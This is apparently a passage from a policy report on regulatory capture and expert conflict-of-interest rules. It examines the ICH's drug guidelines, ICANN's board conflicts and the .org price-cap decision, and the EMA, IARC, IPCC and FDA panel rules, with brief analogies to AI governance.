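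Annual fees from all members now fund the ICH. According to *ICH Transparency* (Brennan, 2017), its 2017 budget was about $1.7 million. Ordinary members, whether regulators or industry associations, each paid about $20,000, and founding members each paid about $238,000. If all six founders paid that amount, the three founding industry associations covered about 42% of the budget. The industry's share was still large, but because regulators also paid, the ICH no longer relied on companies for most of its money.

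Companies contribute more than the budget shows. The members' experts do nearly all the scientific work because the secretariat is small, with only five staff in 2018, according to the Graduate Institute (2018). Members pay for their own people to attend, so companies and their associations bear the cost of the industry experts' work.

### Shorter animal tests

Merging three sets of rules into one can mean adopting the strictest, the loosest or something in between. In *Progress, Innovation and Regulatory Science in Drug Development* (2002), the sociologist John Abraham and his co-author Tim Reed examined what the ICH did with toxicology standards during the 1990s and concluded that harmonisation had loosened them. They argued that regulators and large companies had justified this with claims about innovation and scientific progress that the evidence did not support.

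The guideline on chronic toxicity tests is a good example. In these tests, researchers give animals a drug for months and look for organ damage. Regulators want results from a rodent, usually the rat, and from a second species, often the dog. At its first conference in 1991, the ICH agreed to cut the rat study from 12 months to six. The FDA had wanted 12 months for the second species, while European regulators accepted six. The final guideline, adopted in 1998, set nine months for the second species but let the Europeans keep accepting six.

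A 12-month study reveals everything a six-month study of the same design would, plus anything that appears later, so shortening it can only lose information about the drug. Ending duplication did not require shorter studies, because a company could have satisfied every regulator with one 12-month study in each species. By choosing six and nine months, the ICH saved companies time as well as sparing them repeat studies.

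There were scientific arguments for the change. For drugs that people will take long-term, companies usually run rat studies of up to two years to check for cancer, and these can also reveal other late damage. Some findings in old animals reflect ageing and are a poor guide to risks in people. When the FDA published the guideline in 1999, it did not simply give way but listed cases in which 12 months might still be better for the second species, such as drugs that act on a new target in the body.

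Abraham and Reed give strong evidence for the direction of the change, but they do not show how much safety patients lost. The companies' influence is also hard to separate from the regulators' own aims, because many regulators wanted to use fewer animals and approve useful drugs sooner, and they agreed to the new durations.

### Choices inside technical guidelines

The ICH has always described its guidelines as technical and scientific. Dagron argues that some of them also settle commercial, political or ethical questions, which makes it more important who writes them.

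Dagron's first example is drugs for long-term use against conditions that do not threaten life. The ICH recommended that companies treat 300 to 600 patients for six months before approval, although scientists knew that some side effects take longer to appear. She calls this a political choice, because it leaves more of the risk for regulators to discover once the drug is on sale. The guideline also provides for about 100 patients to take the drug for a year, which weakens her point but doesn't refute it.

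If a side effect strikes a share *p* of patients, the chance of seeing at least one case among *n* patients is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a drug harms one patient in 1,000 within the first six months. A trial with 600 patients has about a 45% chance of including a case, and a trial with 300 has about 26%. If the harm appears only after six months, it can be seen just in the 100 patients who continue for a year, and the chance falls to about 10%. Larger and longer trials would find more of these harms, but they would also delay drugs that help people. Statisticians can estimate this tradeoff, but somebody still has to decide how much risk of late harm is acceptable.

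The second example concerns manufacturing quality, where critics complain that ICH standards are too strict. Large research-based companies can afford the most advanced methods, while generics makers and small firms in developing countries may not be able to. Dagron cites a warning in a 2001 WHO report that an ICH guide on active ingredients would make the supply of starting materials more rigid and affect price and availability. She also cites criticism that some tighter specifications brought no clear gain in safety.

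The two complaints fit different theories of capture. Stigler would have expected stricter quality rules that shut out cheaper competitors, while shorter safety tests resemble the corrosive capture that Carpenter and Moss describe. An industry can seek both if each saves its members money or protects their sales. But strict manufacturing rules can also protect patients, and the critics' evidence does not show how many suppliers the rules drove out or how many bad medicines they prevented.

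Dagron's last example is the 1996 guideline on good clinical practice. The ICH allowed trials with no medical benefit for participants to include people who cannot consent, such as children or unconscious patients, if a representative consented, the foreseeable risks were "low" and the burden on the participant was "minimized and low". International ethics texts required *minimal* risk, which one of them defined as at most a very slight and temporary effect on health. Drug regulators and companies had thus loosened an ethical limit on research in a document they presented as technical.

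### The regulators' case

Regulators defend the ICH mainly by pointing out that a company can now submit one set of data to many authorities instead of repeating trials for each. That spares patients and animals unnecessary experiments and can bring medicines to market sooner. Former officials who contributed to the ICH's anniversary publication also say it has made cooperation between agencies easier, because reviewers in different countries use the same kind of file and can share the work.

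Some ICH work improved safety directly without loosening standards. The ICH's common dictionary of medical terms and its standards for reporting side effects let agencies in different countries recognise the same problem quickly. Other guidelines made companies pay more attention to children and older people, whom earlier drug trials had often neglected.

The industry's participation helps to explain why so many guidelines came into use. WHO has the legal authority to adopt binding global standards for medicines, but Dagron acknowledges that the ICH has done far more to harmonise approval requirements. Its members include the agencies that regulate the largest markets and the companies that have to follow the rules, and both know what is feasible. This success worries her because countries that had no part in drafting ICH guidelines now follow them, and world trade law encourages governments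 to base their rules on international standards.

Most of the evidence for the ICH's benefits comes from people with a stake in it. The anniversary publication consists largely of testimony from current and former regulators and industry representatives, and gives no count of the trials avoided or months saved. Removing duplicate tests must have saved something, because national rules did differ before the ICH. It is much less clear how much of the saving reached patients as faster access or lower prices.

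The critics' evidence has a similar gap. Dagron noted that the working groups' discussions were confidential, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company expert or a regulator first proposed a shorter study. Since 2017 the ICH has published the names of working group members, but the names don't show who argued for what.

Later results don't offer an easy test either. If regulators withdrew more or fewer drugs for safety reasons after a guideline changed, the difference would be hard to attribute to the guideline, because agencies also sped up their reviews in those years and the kinds of drugs on the market changed. The ICH's own reporting standards also made side effects easier to detect, so withdrawals could have risen even if new drugs had become no more dangerous.

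## ICANN: the industry sits inside the governing body

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the internet's naming system, gives industry a larger role than the ICH, where drug companies lost their vote on guidelines in 2012. People who work for companies with an interest in ICANN's decisions sit and vote on its board, though they have to stand aside when they have a direct stake.

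### Who runs the domain name system

Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and the domain name system lets people type a name such as icann.org instead. The last part of the name, here .org, is a top-level domain. ICANN, a non-profit corporation founded in California in 1998, decides which top-level domains exist and on what terms companies may run them.

Registries and registrars do the daily work. A registry keeps the master list of names for one ending, and a registrar sells names to the public. The International Centre for Dispute Resolution's *Final Declaration of the Independent Review Process Panel* (2022), a ruling on .org prices, gives the example of an organisation called Noname that buys noname.org from a registrar such as Namecheap. The registrar buys the name from the registry for .org, the Public Interest Registry (PIR). ICANN's power over both kinds of company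 comes from its contracts with them.

Policy for generic domain endings such as .org (but not national ones such as .uk) starts in a council with two houses. One consists of registries and registrars, which are under contract with ICANN, and the other of business users, trademark lawyers, internet providers and non-commercial groups. Most decisions need a majority in each house, so the registries and registrars can block a proposal that everyone else supports. If the council adopts a policy by a large enough majority, ICANN's board can reject it only with a two-thirds vote.

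Governments advise ICANN through a committee that has a nonvoting seat on the board, but the board needs a 60% majority to reject advice the committee adopts by consensus. A separate committee represents individual users, and the board can reject its advice more easily.

ICANN's board has 16 voting members. A Nominating Committee chooses eight of them, and most of the committee's members come from groups that already take part in ICANN.

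Registries and registrars supply most of ICANN's income, through fixed fees and a small charge for each name registered or renewed. Verisign, the registry for .com and .net, contributed $55 million a year, according to a complaint by the former director Michael Palage reported in Domain Incite's *Verisign predicts more gloom as registrars shun .com growth*. That is more than a third of ICANN's budget of roughly $145 million. Registries can't take their fees to another regulator, as the savings institutions in Kwak's example could, and this gives ICANN some protection. But ICANN still earns more when the industry sells more names.

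### The vote on new domain endings

In 2011 there were only 22 generic domain endings, such as .com. The policy council had begun planning a large expansion in 2005, and the board accepted its recommendations in 2008. ICANN staff then spent three years writing and rewriting the rules for applicants. Anyone who paid the $185,000 fee would be able to apply for nearly any word.

Supporters expected more competition and choice. Trademark owners and advertisers expected to pay for names they did not want, to keep them from impostors. Critics also said ICANN would profit. In CircleID's *ICANN and Ethics*, Philip Corwin, a lawyer who then represented domain-name investors and later worked for Verisign, calculated that 1,000 applications would bring in $185 million, nearly three times ICANN's annual budget. ICANN eventually received 1,930. The application fee was supposed to cover the cost of the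 programme, including expected lawsuits.

The board approved the plan in Singapore on 20 June 2011, by 13 votes to one with two abstentions. Bruce Tonkin, who later became vice-chair, stood aside because he worked for a registrar. Another director, Mike Silber, complained that the board was rushing to meet "ego-driven deadlines", since the chair, Peter Dengate Thrush, and another strong supporter of the plan were about to leave.

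Dengate Thrush's term ended four days after the vote. That afternoon Top Level Domain Holdings, a London company that planned to apply for new domain endings, approached him about a job. Within three weeks he signed a contract to become its executive chairman. The company had almost no revenue, and its prospects depended on winning endings from ICANN. Murphy (2011), in *Former ICANN chair joins M+M*, reported that he received options on 15 million shares at 8 pence each, roughly the market price. Each penny rise in the share price would add £150,000 to the value of the full set of options.

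He defended the move to the trade site Domain Name Wire, saying "There are no provisions that stop it" and that some serving directors already worked for companies that might profit. The head of the company's main subsidiary said he had wanted to hire him for about ten years but opened talks only after he left ICANN.

He was right about the rules. ICANN's conflict-of-interest policy covered contracts and other transactions between ICANN and a company, but not votes on general policy. Corwin showed that a director could discuss a well-paid job with a company that stood to gain from an upcoming vote, and this would not count as a financial interest unless ICANN was negotiating with the company at the time.

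Corwin found "absolutely no evidence" that Dengate Thrush had voted or hurried the vote for improper reasons, since he had supported new domain endings throughout his time as chair. But Corwin argued that people can reach unwritten understandings that nobody can ever document, so ethics rules have to deal with appearances too.

The criticism soon spread beyond the industry. The Washington Post ran the story under a headline about a "revolving door". US senator Ron Wyden asked the Commerce Department, which contracted ICANN to manage the top of the naming system, to apply its own staff's ethics rules to ICANN. Barnold Law's *Revolving doors?* (2011), a post on a legal blog, noted that others had called the whole expansion an expression of regulatory capture.

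The European Commission proposed paying directors, forbidding them outside jobs and banning them from working for ICANN's contractors for two years after they left. Corwin objected that only the rich or the retired could afford to serve under these rules. He also thought the two-year ban covered the wrong companies, because it left out those that gained from ICANN's decisions without having a contract and included any ordinary corporation that ran a domain ending for its own brand.

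### Stricter rules and their limits

The board adopted new rules in December 2011, which ICANN's *Board Member Rules on Conflicts of Interest for New gTLDs* (2011) sets out:

- Directors involved in an application for a new ending may not vote on it, discuss it or see unpublished information about it.
- Directors who approve an application may not work for any company involved in that ending for 12 months after the decision.
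- If the board needs an excluded director's expertise, it may invite that person to a limited discussion, and the minutes must identify the expert and the nature of the discussion.

The third rule is a sensible compromise, because it lets the board hear from someone who understands the business without giving that person a vote. The second rule would not have stopped Dengate Thrush, because he had voted to launch the programme, not to approve a particular application, so the 12-month ban would not have applied to him. An AI body that barred its officials only from working for companies whose models they had approved would leave the same gap for officials who wrote the general rules.

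Recusal was becoming hard to manage. In February 2012 seven of the 21 people on the board, including the chair and vice-chair, left a discussion of new domain endings. Four of them had votes, so at most 12 voting directors remained. The board needed nine for a quorum and could not have acted if eight voting directors had stood aside. The chair, Steve Crocker, had voted on the programme as recently as December, although a company that ran registries had invested in his firm.

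ICANN then moved these decisions to a committee of directors who had no conflicts, or whose conflicts a subcommittee considered "mitigated". By May 2012, three of the committee's 12 voting members were in the second group, according to Domain Incite's *10 Years Ago… new gTLDs, ICANN pay, DNS abuse and ethics* and earlier reports on the same site. ICANN did not publish details of how directors had mitigated their conflicts. One member, Judith Vasquez, had applied for a domain ending herself before withdrawing the application, and had voted on the programme as late as February. A director whom the subcommittee excluded complained that he could not appeal.

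ICANN's chief executive, Rod Beckstrom, was also dissatisfied, and criticised his own board in a speech at a public meeting in Costa Rica in March 2012, a few months before he was due to leave. He said ICANN had to put commercial interests in their proper place, and asked how it could do so when its top leaders all came from the industry it was meant to coordinate. In *Opening Ceremony Speech, 43rd ICANN International Meeting*, Beckstrom (2012) accepted that industry experience was useful on a board, but he wanted every member of the Nominating Committee to be free of conflicts of interest and every director they chose to be financially independent of the industry.

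Crocker replied that these were Beckstrom's "personal views" and that a review was under way. The US government had more leverage, and that month the Commerce Department rejected all bids for its contract, including ICANN's, partly because none offered a strong enough conflict-of-interest policy. *Ethics Fight Over Domain Names Intensifies* (Pfanner, 2012), a New York Times report, describes the warning that ICANN could lose a central role. The department extended the old contract for six months, and ICANN won the new one in July. But Beckstrom's main proposal failed, and registries and registrars still send delegates to the Nominating Committee.

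### The price and sale of .org

The .org ending is popular with charities and other non-profits. PIR, which has run it since 2003, is itself a non-profit owned by another, the Internet Society. Until 2019, PIR's contract with ICANN limited price increases to 10% a year. Prices could still double in just over seven years, but the limit kept the registry from suddenly exploiting customers who could not easily leave, such as a charity that would pay much more rather than change the address on all its leaflets.

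When the contracts for .org, .info and .biz expired in June 2019, ICANN replaced them with versions that had no price cap. It wanted them to resemble the standard contract for newer domain endings, which had never included a cap. Dennis Carlton, an economist hired by ICANN, had concluded in 2009 that capping prices for new endings would bring customers little benefit. His reasoning does not carry over easily to .org, because a new ending has to attract customers away from established ones, while .org already had customers who would find it costly to switch.

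Namecheap, the registrar that later challenged the decision, says over 3,000 public comments opposed removing the caps. ICANN staff negotiated the new contracts, mostly by telephone, and briefed the board at a January 2019 workshop that has no minutes. The staff then approved the contracts without a formal board decision.

Less than five months later, the Internet Society agreed to sell PIR to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.13 billion. PIR would become a for-profit company and take on a loan of $360 million. Removing the caps had made PIR more attractive to a private equity buyer, because its owner could now charge more.

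The bid also revived the argument about the revolving door. Journalists reported at the time that Fadi Chehadé, who had succeeded Beckstrom and left ICANN in 2016, was advising Ethos. His former deputy at ICANN, Akram Atallah, by then ran Donuts, a large registry that Ethos's founder had bought while at another firm. By late 2021 Chehadé was helping to run Ethos, which had since acquired Donuts. He had left ICANN more than three years before the bid, so neither ICANN's 12-month rule nor the Commission's proposed two-year ban would have prevented his involvement. Someone in his position may still know which staff to talk to and which arguments persuade the board. No public evidence shows that he influenced ICANN's handling of the caps or the sale.

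PIR needed ICANN's consent, which the contract did not allow ICANN to withhold unreasonably. Ethos tried to meet the objections by offering a limit on price rises until 2027 and a Stewardship Council with a veto over changes to policies on censorship and customers' data. After about 30 briefings, the board refused on 30 April 2020, with one member standing aside. ICANN's *Approved Board Resolutions* (2020) gives several reasons:

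- The loan would benefit the sellers and investors but not PIR, and could threaten its stability.
- Ethos had no record of running a registry, and PIR would not disclose exactly how much each investor would own.
- PIR's own board would approve the members of the Stewardship Council, which "could become captured by or beholden to the for-profit interests" of the owners.

The last objection resembles Beckstrom's complaint about ICANN's own Nominating Committee.

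Outside pressure makes the refusal harder to interpret. California's attorney general supervises the state's non-profit corporations, including ICANN. He sent ICANN a subpoena in January 2020, and two weeks before the decision he urged it to reject the sale and threatened "whatever action necessary" to protect non-profit groups. The board said his letter was one factor but did not by itself determine the result. Domain Name Wire suggested that ICANN might have weighed a court fight with Ethos against one with the attorney general. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Stakeholder Feedback and AG Intervention Halt the Sale of .ORG* (2020) credits both him and the public campaign. An independent board might have reached the same decision without him, but this case can't show that.

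### What the review panel found

Namecheap took the price decision to ICANN's independent review process, in which outside arbitrators decide whether ICANN has broken its own bylaws. The three arbitrators ruled in December 2022 that removing the caps was a policy decision for the board, not for staff acting alone, and that ICANN had broken its commitment to transparency. Among other things, it had failed to answer comments about .org's market power and the cost of switching, had misapplied Carlton's 2009 analysis, and had kept no record of its internal decision-making except in legally privileged documents.

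The arbitrators did not bring back the caps. They could declare that ICANN had broken its rules, but could only recommend a remedy. They advised the board to hire an economist and reconsider. Murphy (2023), in *IRP panel tells ICANN to stop being so secretive, again*, placed the ruling in a "dismal record" of similar defeats for ICANN. Domain Name Wire's *ICANN on Namecheap decision* (2023) notes that ICANN's summary stressed the points on which Namecheap lost.

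Namecheap sued in a Los Angeles court in February 2024, after more than a year without action on the recommendations. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024) records that in November the board asked its chief executive to consider whether clearer guidance on decisions and public comments would be useful, though it noted that such guidance already existed. The 2019 contracts still give customers some protection. Registries must announce price increases in advance, and customers can renew for up to ten years at the old price, according to BTW Media.

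### Declaring interests

ICANN publishes a list of its directors' and officers' interests over the past 12 months, including their relatives' jobs. One director is a senior lawyer at Amazon, which runs registries and a registrar, and others head the registries for Canada's and Chile's national domains. Non-voting board members include employees of Google and Identity Digital (formerly Donuts). The public can therefore see that the industry has a strong presence on the board, but not how members' interests affect a particular vote.

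Until recently, ICANN let people who help write its policy withhold the names of those they represented if "professional ethical obligations" prevented disclosure. The exception mainly suited lawyers in private practice. A review of 351 statements suggested that only one person had used it, but Switzerland's representative argued that even a few hidden clients damaged trust in the whole system.

Governments pressed ICANN to end the exception, and registries and registrars agreed. In 2023 these companies had blocked a milder reform because it kept the exception, although the council's other house supported it unanimously. Lawyers and trademark groups wanted to keep the exception. The Intellectual Property Constituency, which represents trademark and copyright owners within ICANN, said ending it would violate clients' right to a lawyer. Others worried about trade secrets. For example, if a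 lawyer working on rules for new domain endings had to name Coca-Cola as a client, Pepsi might guess that Coca-Cola planned to apply for .coke.

Supporters replied that US lobbyists already have to make similar disclosures. The board approved the new code in 2025. *ICANN slaps open-mic ban on conflicted lawyers* (Murphy, 2025) reports that the code bars participants who cannot disclose whom they represent on an issue from joining policy work on it or speaking about it at ICANN's public sessions. Anyone who breaks the code can lose the right to take part in policy-making.

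The rule burdens some groups far more than others. Registrars attend openly as registrars, so disclosure changes little for them, while a trademark lawyer may have to either disclose a client's secret or stay out of the discussion. Governments are exempt from revealing who has lobbied them, because ICANN assumes that their national transparency laws will cover it. A company that wants to stay hidden can therefore still try to persuade a government to argue its case.

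### How strong is the case for capture?

The removal of price caps on .org domains is the best evidence for capture, because it clearly helped registries, possibly at their customers' expense. It still falls short of Carpenter and Moss's three conditions. ICANN is supposed to serve the whole internet community, and Corwin remarked that an organisation accountable to everybody is accountable to no one in particular. A uniform contract and a low price could each count as the public interest. The arbitrators mostly judged how ICANN made the decision, not whether it left customers worse off. The secrecy of the process makes the decision suspicious, but it also prevents outsiders from establishing how hard the registries pushed for the change. Staff did much of the negotiating by telephone, and ICANN withheld its internal records as privileged.

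Other evidence points away from capture. ICANN's refusal to approve the sale blocked a billion-dollar deal for investors and denied the Internet Society an endowment it wanted. The industry is also divided. Namecheap fought the removal of the price caps because registrars buy from registries and suffer when wholesale prices rise. Many companies supported the new domain endings, but ICANN also had a long-standing mandate to create them, and it added trademark protections that many applicants disliked.

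Palage warned of a slower change, in which ICANN was "becoming a trade association" as the industry made up a growing share of its participants. At the last count before ICANN stopped publishing the figures in 2020, 39% of attendees at its meetings came from the domain industry. He also argued that four American companies controlled almost the entire market for generic registries. ICANN dismissed his complaint because he had not shown how its actions had injured him, without deciding whether he was right.

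Governments often pushed ICANN towards stricter rules, but they had their own interests. Corwin writes that influential governments backed unbalanced trademark protections after brand owners lobbied them intensively. The Commission wanted governments to have a veto over every new domain ending, and Brazil, India and South Africa proposed a United Nations body to oversee ICANN.

Governments can also help a registry. The US Commerce Department has long controlled the wholesale price of .com through its own agreement with Verisign. In 2018 it ended a price freeze and allowed increases of 7% in four of every six years. ICANN amended its contract to match in 2020, and Verisign separately agreed to pay ICANN $20 million over five years for work on internet security.

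## Medicines agencies and cancer panels: rules on experts' interests

Medicines agencies have dealt with experts' conflicts of interest for longer and in more detail than ICANN, which wrote its strictest conflict rules after a scandal. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes its experts' ties to industry and specifies what each tie bars them from doing. The FDA holds its advisory committee meetings in public, so researchers can compare members' ties with their votes, whereas outsiders can rarely tell how an ICANN director's interests affected a vote. Neither agency lets drug company employees vote on medicines, but company scientists help draft the ICH guidelines that both agencies apply.

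### How the EMA grades interests

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses new medicines for the European Union. Its main committee recommends whether to approve a medicine, and the European Commission makes the binding decision. Member states appoint most of the committee's members. Fees from drug companies pay for most of the agency's work, so it can't rely on public funding for its independence from the industry.

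Under rules in force since May 2025, every expert must submit a CV and a declaration of interests to the European Medicines Agency (2024), which publishes both on its website. The agency grades each declaration as showing direct interests, indirect interests or none. Direct interests include jobs, consultancies, patents and shares. Indirect interests include running a company's clinical trial at a hospital, a company grant that supports the expert's work, and the direct interests of a partner, parent or child.

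Agency staff then decide what the expert may do, based on the kind of tie, how recent it is and the role the expert would play. These are the main rules for an ordinary committee member:

| Tie to a drug company | While it lasts | For three years afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Job, or consultancy on general matters | No work for the agency | No part in decisions on that company's medicines |
| Consultancy on a particular medicine | No work for the agency | No part in decisions on that medicine |
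| Shares | No work for the agency | No limits |
| Running a company's clinical trial | No part in decisions on that medicine or others for the same condition | No part in decisions on that medicine |
| Partner, parent or child with a direct interest | No part in decisions on that company's medicines | No limits |
| Company grant to the expert's institution | Full part, but may not lead the assessment of that company's medicines | No limits |

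Chairs face tighter limits, as do rapporteurs, the members who lead the assessment of a particular medicine.

Suppose a cardiologist worked on a heart failure drug at a company, left two years ago for a university hospital, and now has a nomination to the main committee. For one more year, the rules would affect her as follows:

- She may not chair the committee.
- She may not discuss or vote on any of her former employer's medicines, or inspect the sites that make them.
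- She may not be rapporteur for her former employer's medicines or for anyone's heart failure drug.
- She may discuss and vote on everything else, including a rival's heart failure drug.

An expert who has kept shares in her old company can't work for the agency until she sells them. She would also be excluded if she took on a new consultancy with any drug company. If her husband still works for her old employer, she must stay out of decisions on its medicines even after the third year. If she decides to go back to industry, she must tell the agency at once, even if she hasn't signed a contract, and her work for the agency stops that day. ICANN had no such rule when its chair moved to a company that planned to apply for new domain endings.

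Under the rule on rival drugs, her stake in the old drug ends when she leaves the company. That is reasonable for her financial interest but less so for her loyalty, since she may still think of it as her drug. The three-year limit has a similar weakness against cultural capture, because an outlook formed over a career in industry may last longer than that. The rules are also uneven. If she had left a pacemaker company instead, she could have joined the committee the next day with no limits.

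According to the European Medicines Agency's annual report on independence, *2025* (2026), only four members of committees and similar groups had interests that the new rules made incompatible with membership, and all four gave them up to stay. The agency checked the declarations of 934 new experts and found errors in 46, including 15 that left out a recent industry tie listed in the expert's own CV. A later check of 225 members found problems in 23 cases, though none had let someone with a competing interest join a discussion that should have been closed to them. These checks largely compare documents supplied by the same expert, so they are more likely to catch careless mistakes than deliberate concealment.

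### The court ruling on Hopveus

In 2018 the French company D & A Pharma applied to sell Hopveus, a treatment for alcohol dependence. The EMA's committee advised against approval. The company asked for a re-examination, and the committee consulted a specially convened group of experts before reaching the same view. The Commission refused approval in July 2020.

Two of the experts had ties to other drug companies. One was running a European trial of AD 04, another company's drug for alcohol dependence, and the other was a consultant to Lundbeck and Janssen. The EU's General Court saw no conflict of interest. It held that AD 04 was not a rival to Hopveus, because AD 04 was for patients who wanted to drink less and Hopveus was for those who wanted to stop. It also noted that the group had reached its opinion collectively and that the company behind Hopveus had no evidence of bias.

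In *D & A Pharma v Commission and EMA* (2024), the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment and annulled the refusal. The judges reasoned that patients can switch between drinking less and stopping, so doctors might well prescribe one drug in place of the other. The company did not have to prove that either expert had behaved badly, because the discussions were confidential and it could never have obtained such proof. A collective opinion can also still reflect one member's influence. The agency needs good experts, but it may not weaken its safeguards "on the pretext of wishing to maximise the number of experts available". The judges also found that the committee should have consulted its standing advisory group on psychiatry.

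The judges did not decide whether Hopveus works, and the science remains unsettled. In September 2026 the EMA's committee reviewed other medicines with the same active substance that Austria and Italy already allow for alcohol dependence. According to the agency's *Sodium oxybate-containing syrup and oral solution for alcohol dependence*, the committee found that their benefits still outweighed their risks, but that new studies were needed because the existing ones had weaknesses. The original refusal may therefore have been scientifically defensible, even though it failed in court because of who had given the advice.

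The ruling also shows that conflict-of-interest rules protect companies from one another. A refusal could have benefited the developer of AD 04, so D & A Pharma was entitled to a panel whose impartiality was not in doubt. A frontier AI developer could use the same argument against a body whose expert advised a competitor. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties similarly warned the Commission in its letter *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024) that AI companies could successfully challenge decisions if the EU's AI panel was not impartial.

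The Court has not treated every tie as disqualifying. According to IEU Monitoring (2023), it held in an earlier case about the cancer drug Aplidin that the General Court had been wrong to equate university hospital experts with drug company employees. Excluding everyone who works at a hospital that deals with the industry would leave few specialists.

### Advising without deciding: IARC and the IPCC

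The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, convenes scientists to judge whether chemicals, foods, types of work and other exposures can cause cancer. When it needs the knowledge of people who have a conflict of interest, it can include them as "invited specialists". They may join the discussion but may not chair the meeting or a subgroup, draft text that describes or interprets cancer data, or take part in the final evaluation. The Preamble to the IARC Monographs, the series that contains the evaluations, sets out the panels' procedures (IARC, 2019).

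The category covers more than industry ties. The invited specialist in IARC's 2015 review of the weedkiller glyphosate received a part-time salary from an environmental group. IARC publishes participants' conflicts and asks people to report any they know of that are undisclosed. IARC's *Advisory Group to Recommend an Update to the Preamble* (2018), the list for a meeting that year, shows that a soft drinks association had paid for one observer's travel and the preparation of her comments.

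The EMA has a stricter version of the same idea, the "expert witness". When only a few people have the necessary knowledge and all of them have conflicts of interest, the agency may invite one to testify. The witness can attend only the part of the meeting at which the applicant company is present, and the company may also ask questions. An invited specialist at IARC, by contrast, hears the panel's debate and can answer a mistaken argument when it comes up. This makes the specialist more useful, but also gives a person with a conflict more chances to persuade the others.

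The American Chemistry Council, which represents chemical companies, objects that IARC limits experts from outside universities and research institutes to observer status, as if they always had a conflict. It also makes the fair point that bias and conflict of interest are different. An academic who has argued for years that a chemical causes cancer may be harder to persuade than a company toxicologist. Conflict rules cover interests rather than opinions because a panel can check who pays an expert, and excluding people for their opinions would remove many who have studied the question.

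The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, makes the same distinction. It adopted a conflict-of-interest policy in 2011, after a review by the InterAcademy Council, an association of science academies, criticised it for having none. Authors and office-holders fill in confidential disclosure forms. A committee that includes members from the IPCC's two parent UN organisations reviews the elected leaders' forms, and the leaders of each working group review their authors' forms. If a conflict can't be resolved, the person may serve only if their contribution is unique and the conflict is manageable, and the IPCC must then disclose the conflict. Confidentiality may encourage people to declare more, but it prevents outsiders from checking how reviewers judged a particular author, such as an oil company employee.

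The InterAcademy Partnership, successor to the InterAcademy Council, has no fixed grades for the interests of experts on its own panels. Its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* says that a tie which is unacceptable in one case may be "even desirable" in another, and relies largely on the nominating academy to judge. That academy knows the candidate best, but it also wants its candidate appointed. The EMA's table is cruder, but a nominating government can't avoid its restrictions by arguing that a candidate's ties are acceptable.

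### Do ties change votes?

The FDA has more than 30 advisory committees, which vote on questions such as whether the agency should approve a drug. The FDA makes the final decision. A financial conflict normally excludes a member, but the FDA can grant a waiver if it needs the person's expertise or considers the interest too small to matter.

An early study came from Public Citizen, a consumer group that had threatened to sue the FDA for more disclosure. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie and colleagues, 2006) examined 221 meetings of 16 drug committees from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one voting participant declared a conflict, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal. For the 76 meetings with a usable yes-or-no vote on a product, the researchers recalculated the result without the members with conflicts. The margin usually became less favourable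 to the drug, but no result was reversed.

They also compared individual members at meetings where the vote was split. Members with any conflict were 1.10 times as likely as the others to vote for the drug. The figure was 1.20 for members with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker. It was 0.74 for members with ties to the maker, but that estimate came from only 11 meetings and was too uncertain to show an effect.

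The result for competitors is odd, because someone paid by a rival firm would seem to gain from a refusal. Lurie and colleagues suggest that the FDA may have screened out people with the strongest ties to the maker, or that any tie may indicate a favourable attitude to industry. The second explanation would be closer to cultural capture than to bribery. In the Los Angeles Times article *Conflicts on FDA Panels Detailed*, John Calfee, an economist at a business-oriented think tank, drew the more reassuring conclusion that leading doctors mostly put their reputations ahead of their financial interests.

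With a much larger sample, Pham-Kanter (2014) could separate members with ties only to the drug's maker from those who also had ties to its competitors. The data covered 1,379 members and 15,739 votes at 379 meetings from 1997 to 2011. The results are odds ratios, which compare each group's odds of voting for the maker with those of members who had no ties:

- Ties only to the maker: 1.49.
- Ties to both the maker and its competitors: 1.16, which is not statistically distinguishable from no effect.
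- Service on an advisory board for the maker alone: 4.97.

If a member without ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, a member with ties would have about a 60% chance at an odds ratio of 1.49 and about an 83% chance at 4.97.

Exclusive ties might matter more for several reasons. A member with ties to competing companies may gain from one and lose from another whichever way the vote goes. An expert whom many companies want to hire can also risk annoying one of them. And a member's views may lead to the tie rather than result from it, because companies tend to choose advisers who already believe in their drugs and might have voted yes without being paid.

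Judging by the published significance levels, the gap between the estimates for exclusive ties (1.49) and mixed ties (1.16) could easily be due to chance. The estimate for mixed ties was not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that mixed ties are harmless. It would be risky to conclude from these data that an expert can remove a conflict of interest by acquiring more ties. The advisory board result is much stronger than the contrast between exclusive and mixed ties.

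The evidence on whether conflicts of interest sway experts' votes is mixed. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* reports that advisory committee members with conflicts under the FDA's narrow definition had a weak tendency to vote for approval. Under a broader definition, members with conflicts were significantly less likely to vote for approval. Members' level of expertise explained their votes better than their finances did.

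Voting data cannot show whether a respected member with a conflict persuaded others during the discussion, because the votes of those persuaded would count as votes by people without conflicts. The data also miss undeclared ties and any money that a member hopes to earn later. They don't show who was right either, since a member paid by a drug's maker may vote for the drug because it works.

Having advisory committees free of conflicts of interest does not guarantee a cautious regulator. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, the FDA followed its committees' votes in most cases between 2010 and 2021. When they disagreed, the FDA was more often the one in favour of approval. It also asked its committees for fewer votes over the period.

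The clearest association with money involves people who have no vote, the members of the public who speak at FDA meetings. The agency encourages them to disclose their interests but can't make them. *PharmaVoice*, a trade publication, describes an analysis of 1,481 such statements in which 43% came from speakers who disclosed a conflict. It reports that more than a third of the disclosed ties were travel paid for by a company. *Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees*, a systematic review, found that speakers with financial conflicts had three to six times the odds of giving favourable testimony. Companies probably pay for the travel of patients whom their drug has helped, so the money may affect who speaks more than what they think, but the committee still hears a selected group.

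### What disclosure does

In 2002 the FDA began requiring panel members to disclose much more about their conflicts of interest at meetings about particular products, including the type and value of each conflict and whether it involved the drug's maker or a competitor. Lurie and colleagues found that compliance rose to at least 94%, but that rates of conflict and recusal hardly changed. The new rules did not require members to name the competitor, and the share who did so fell from 54% to 1%.

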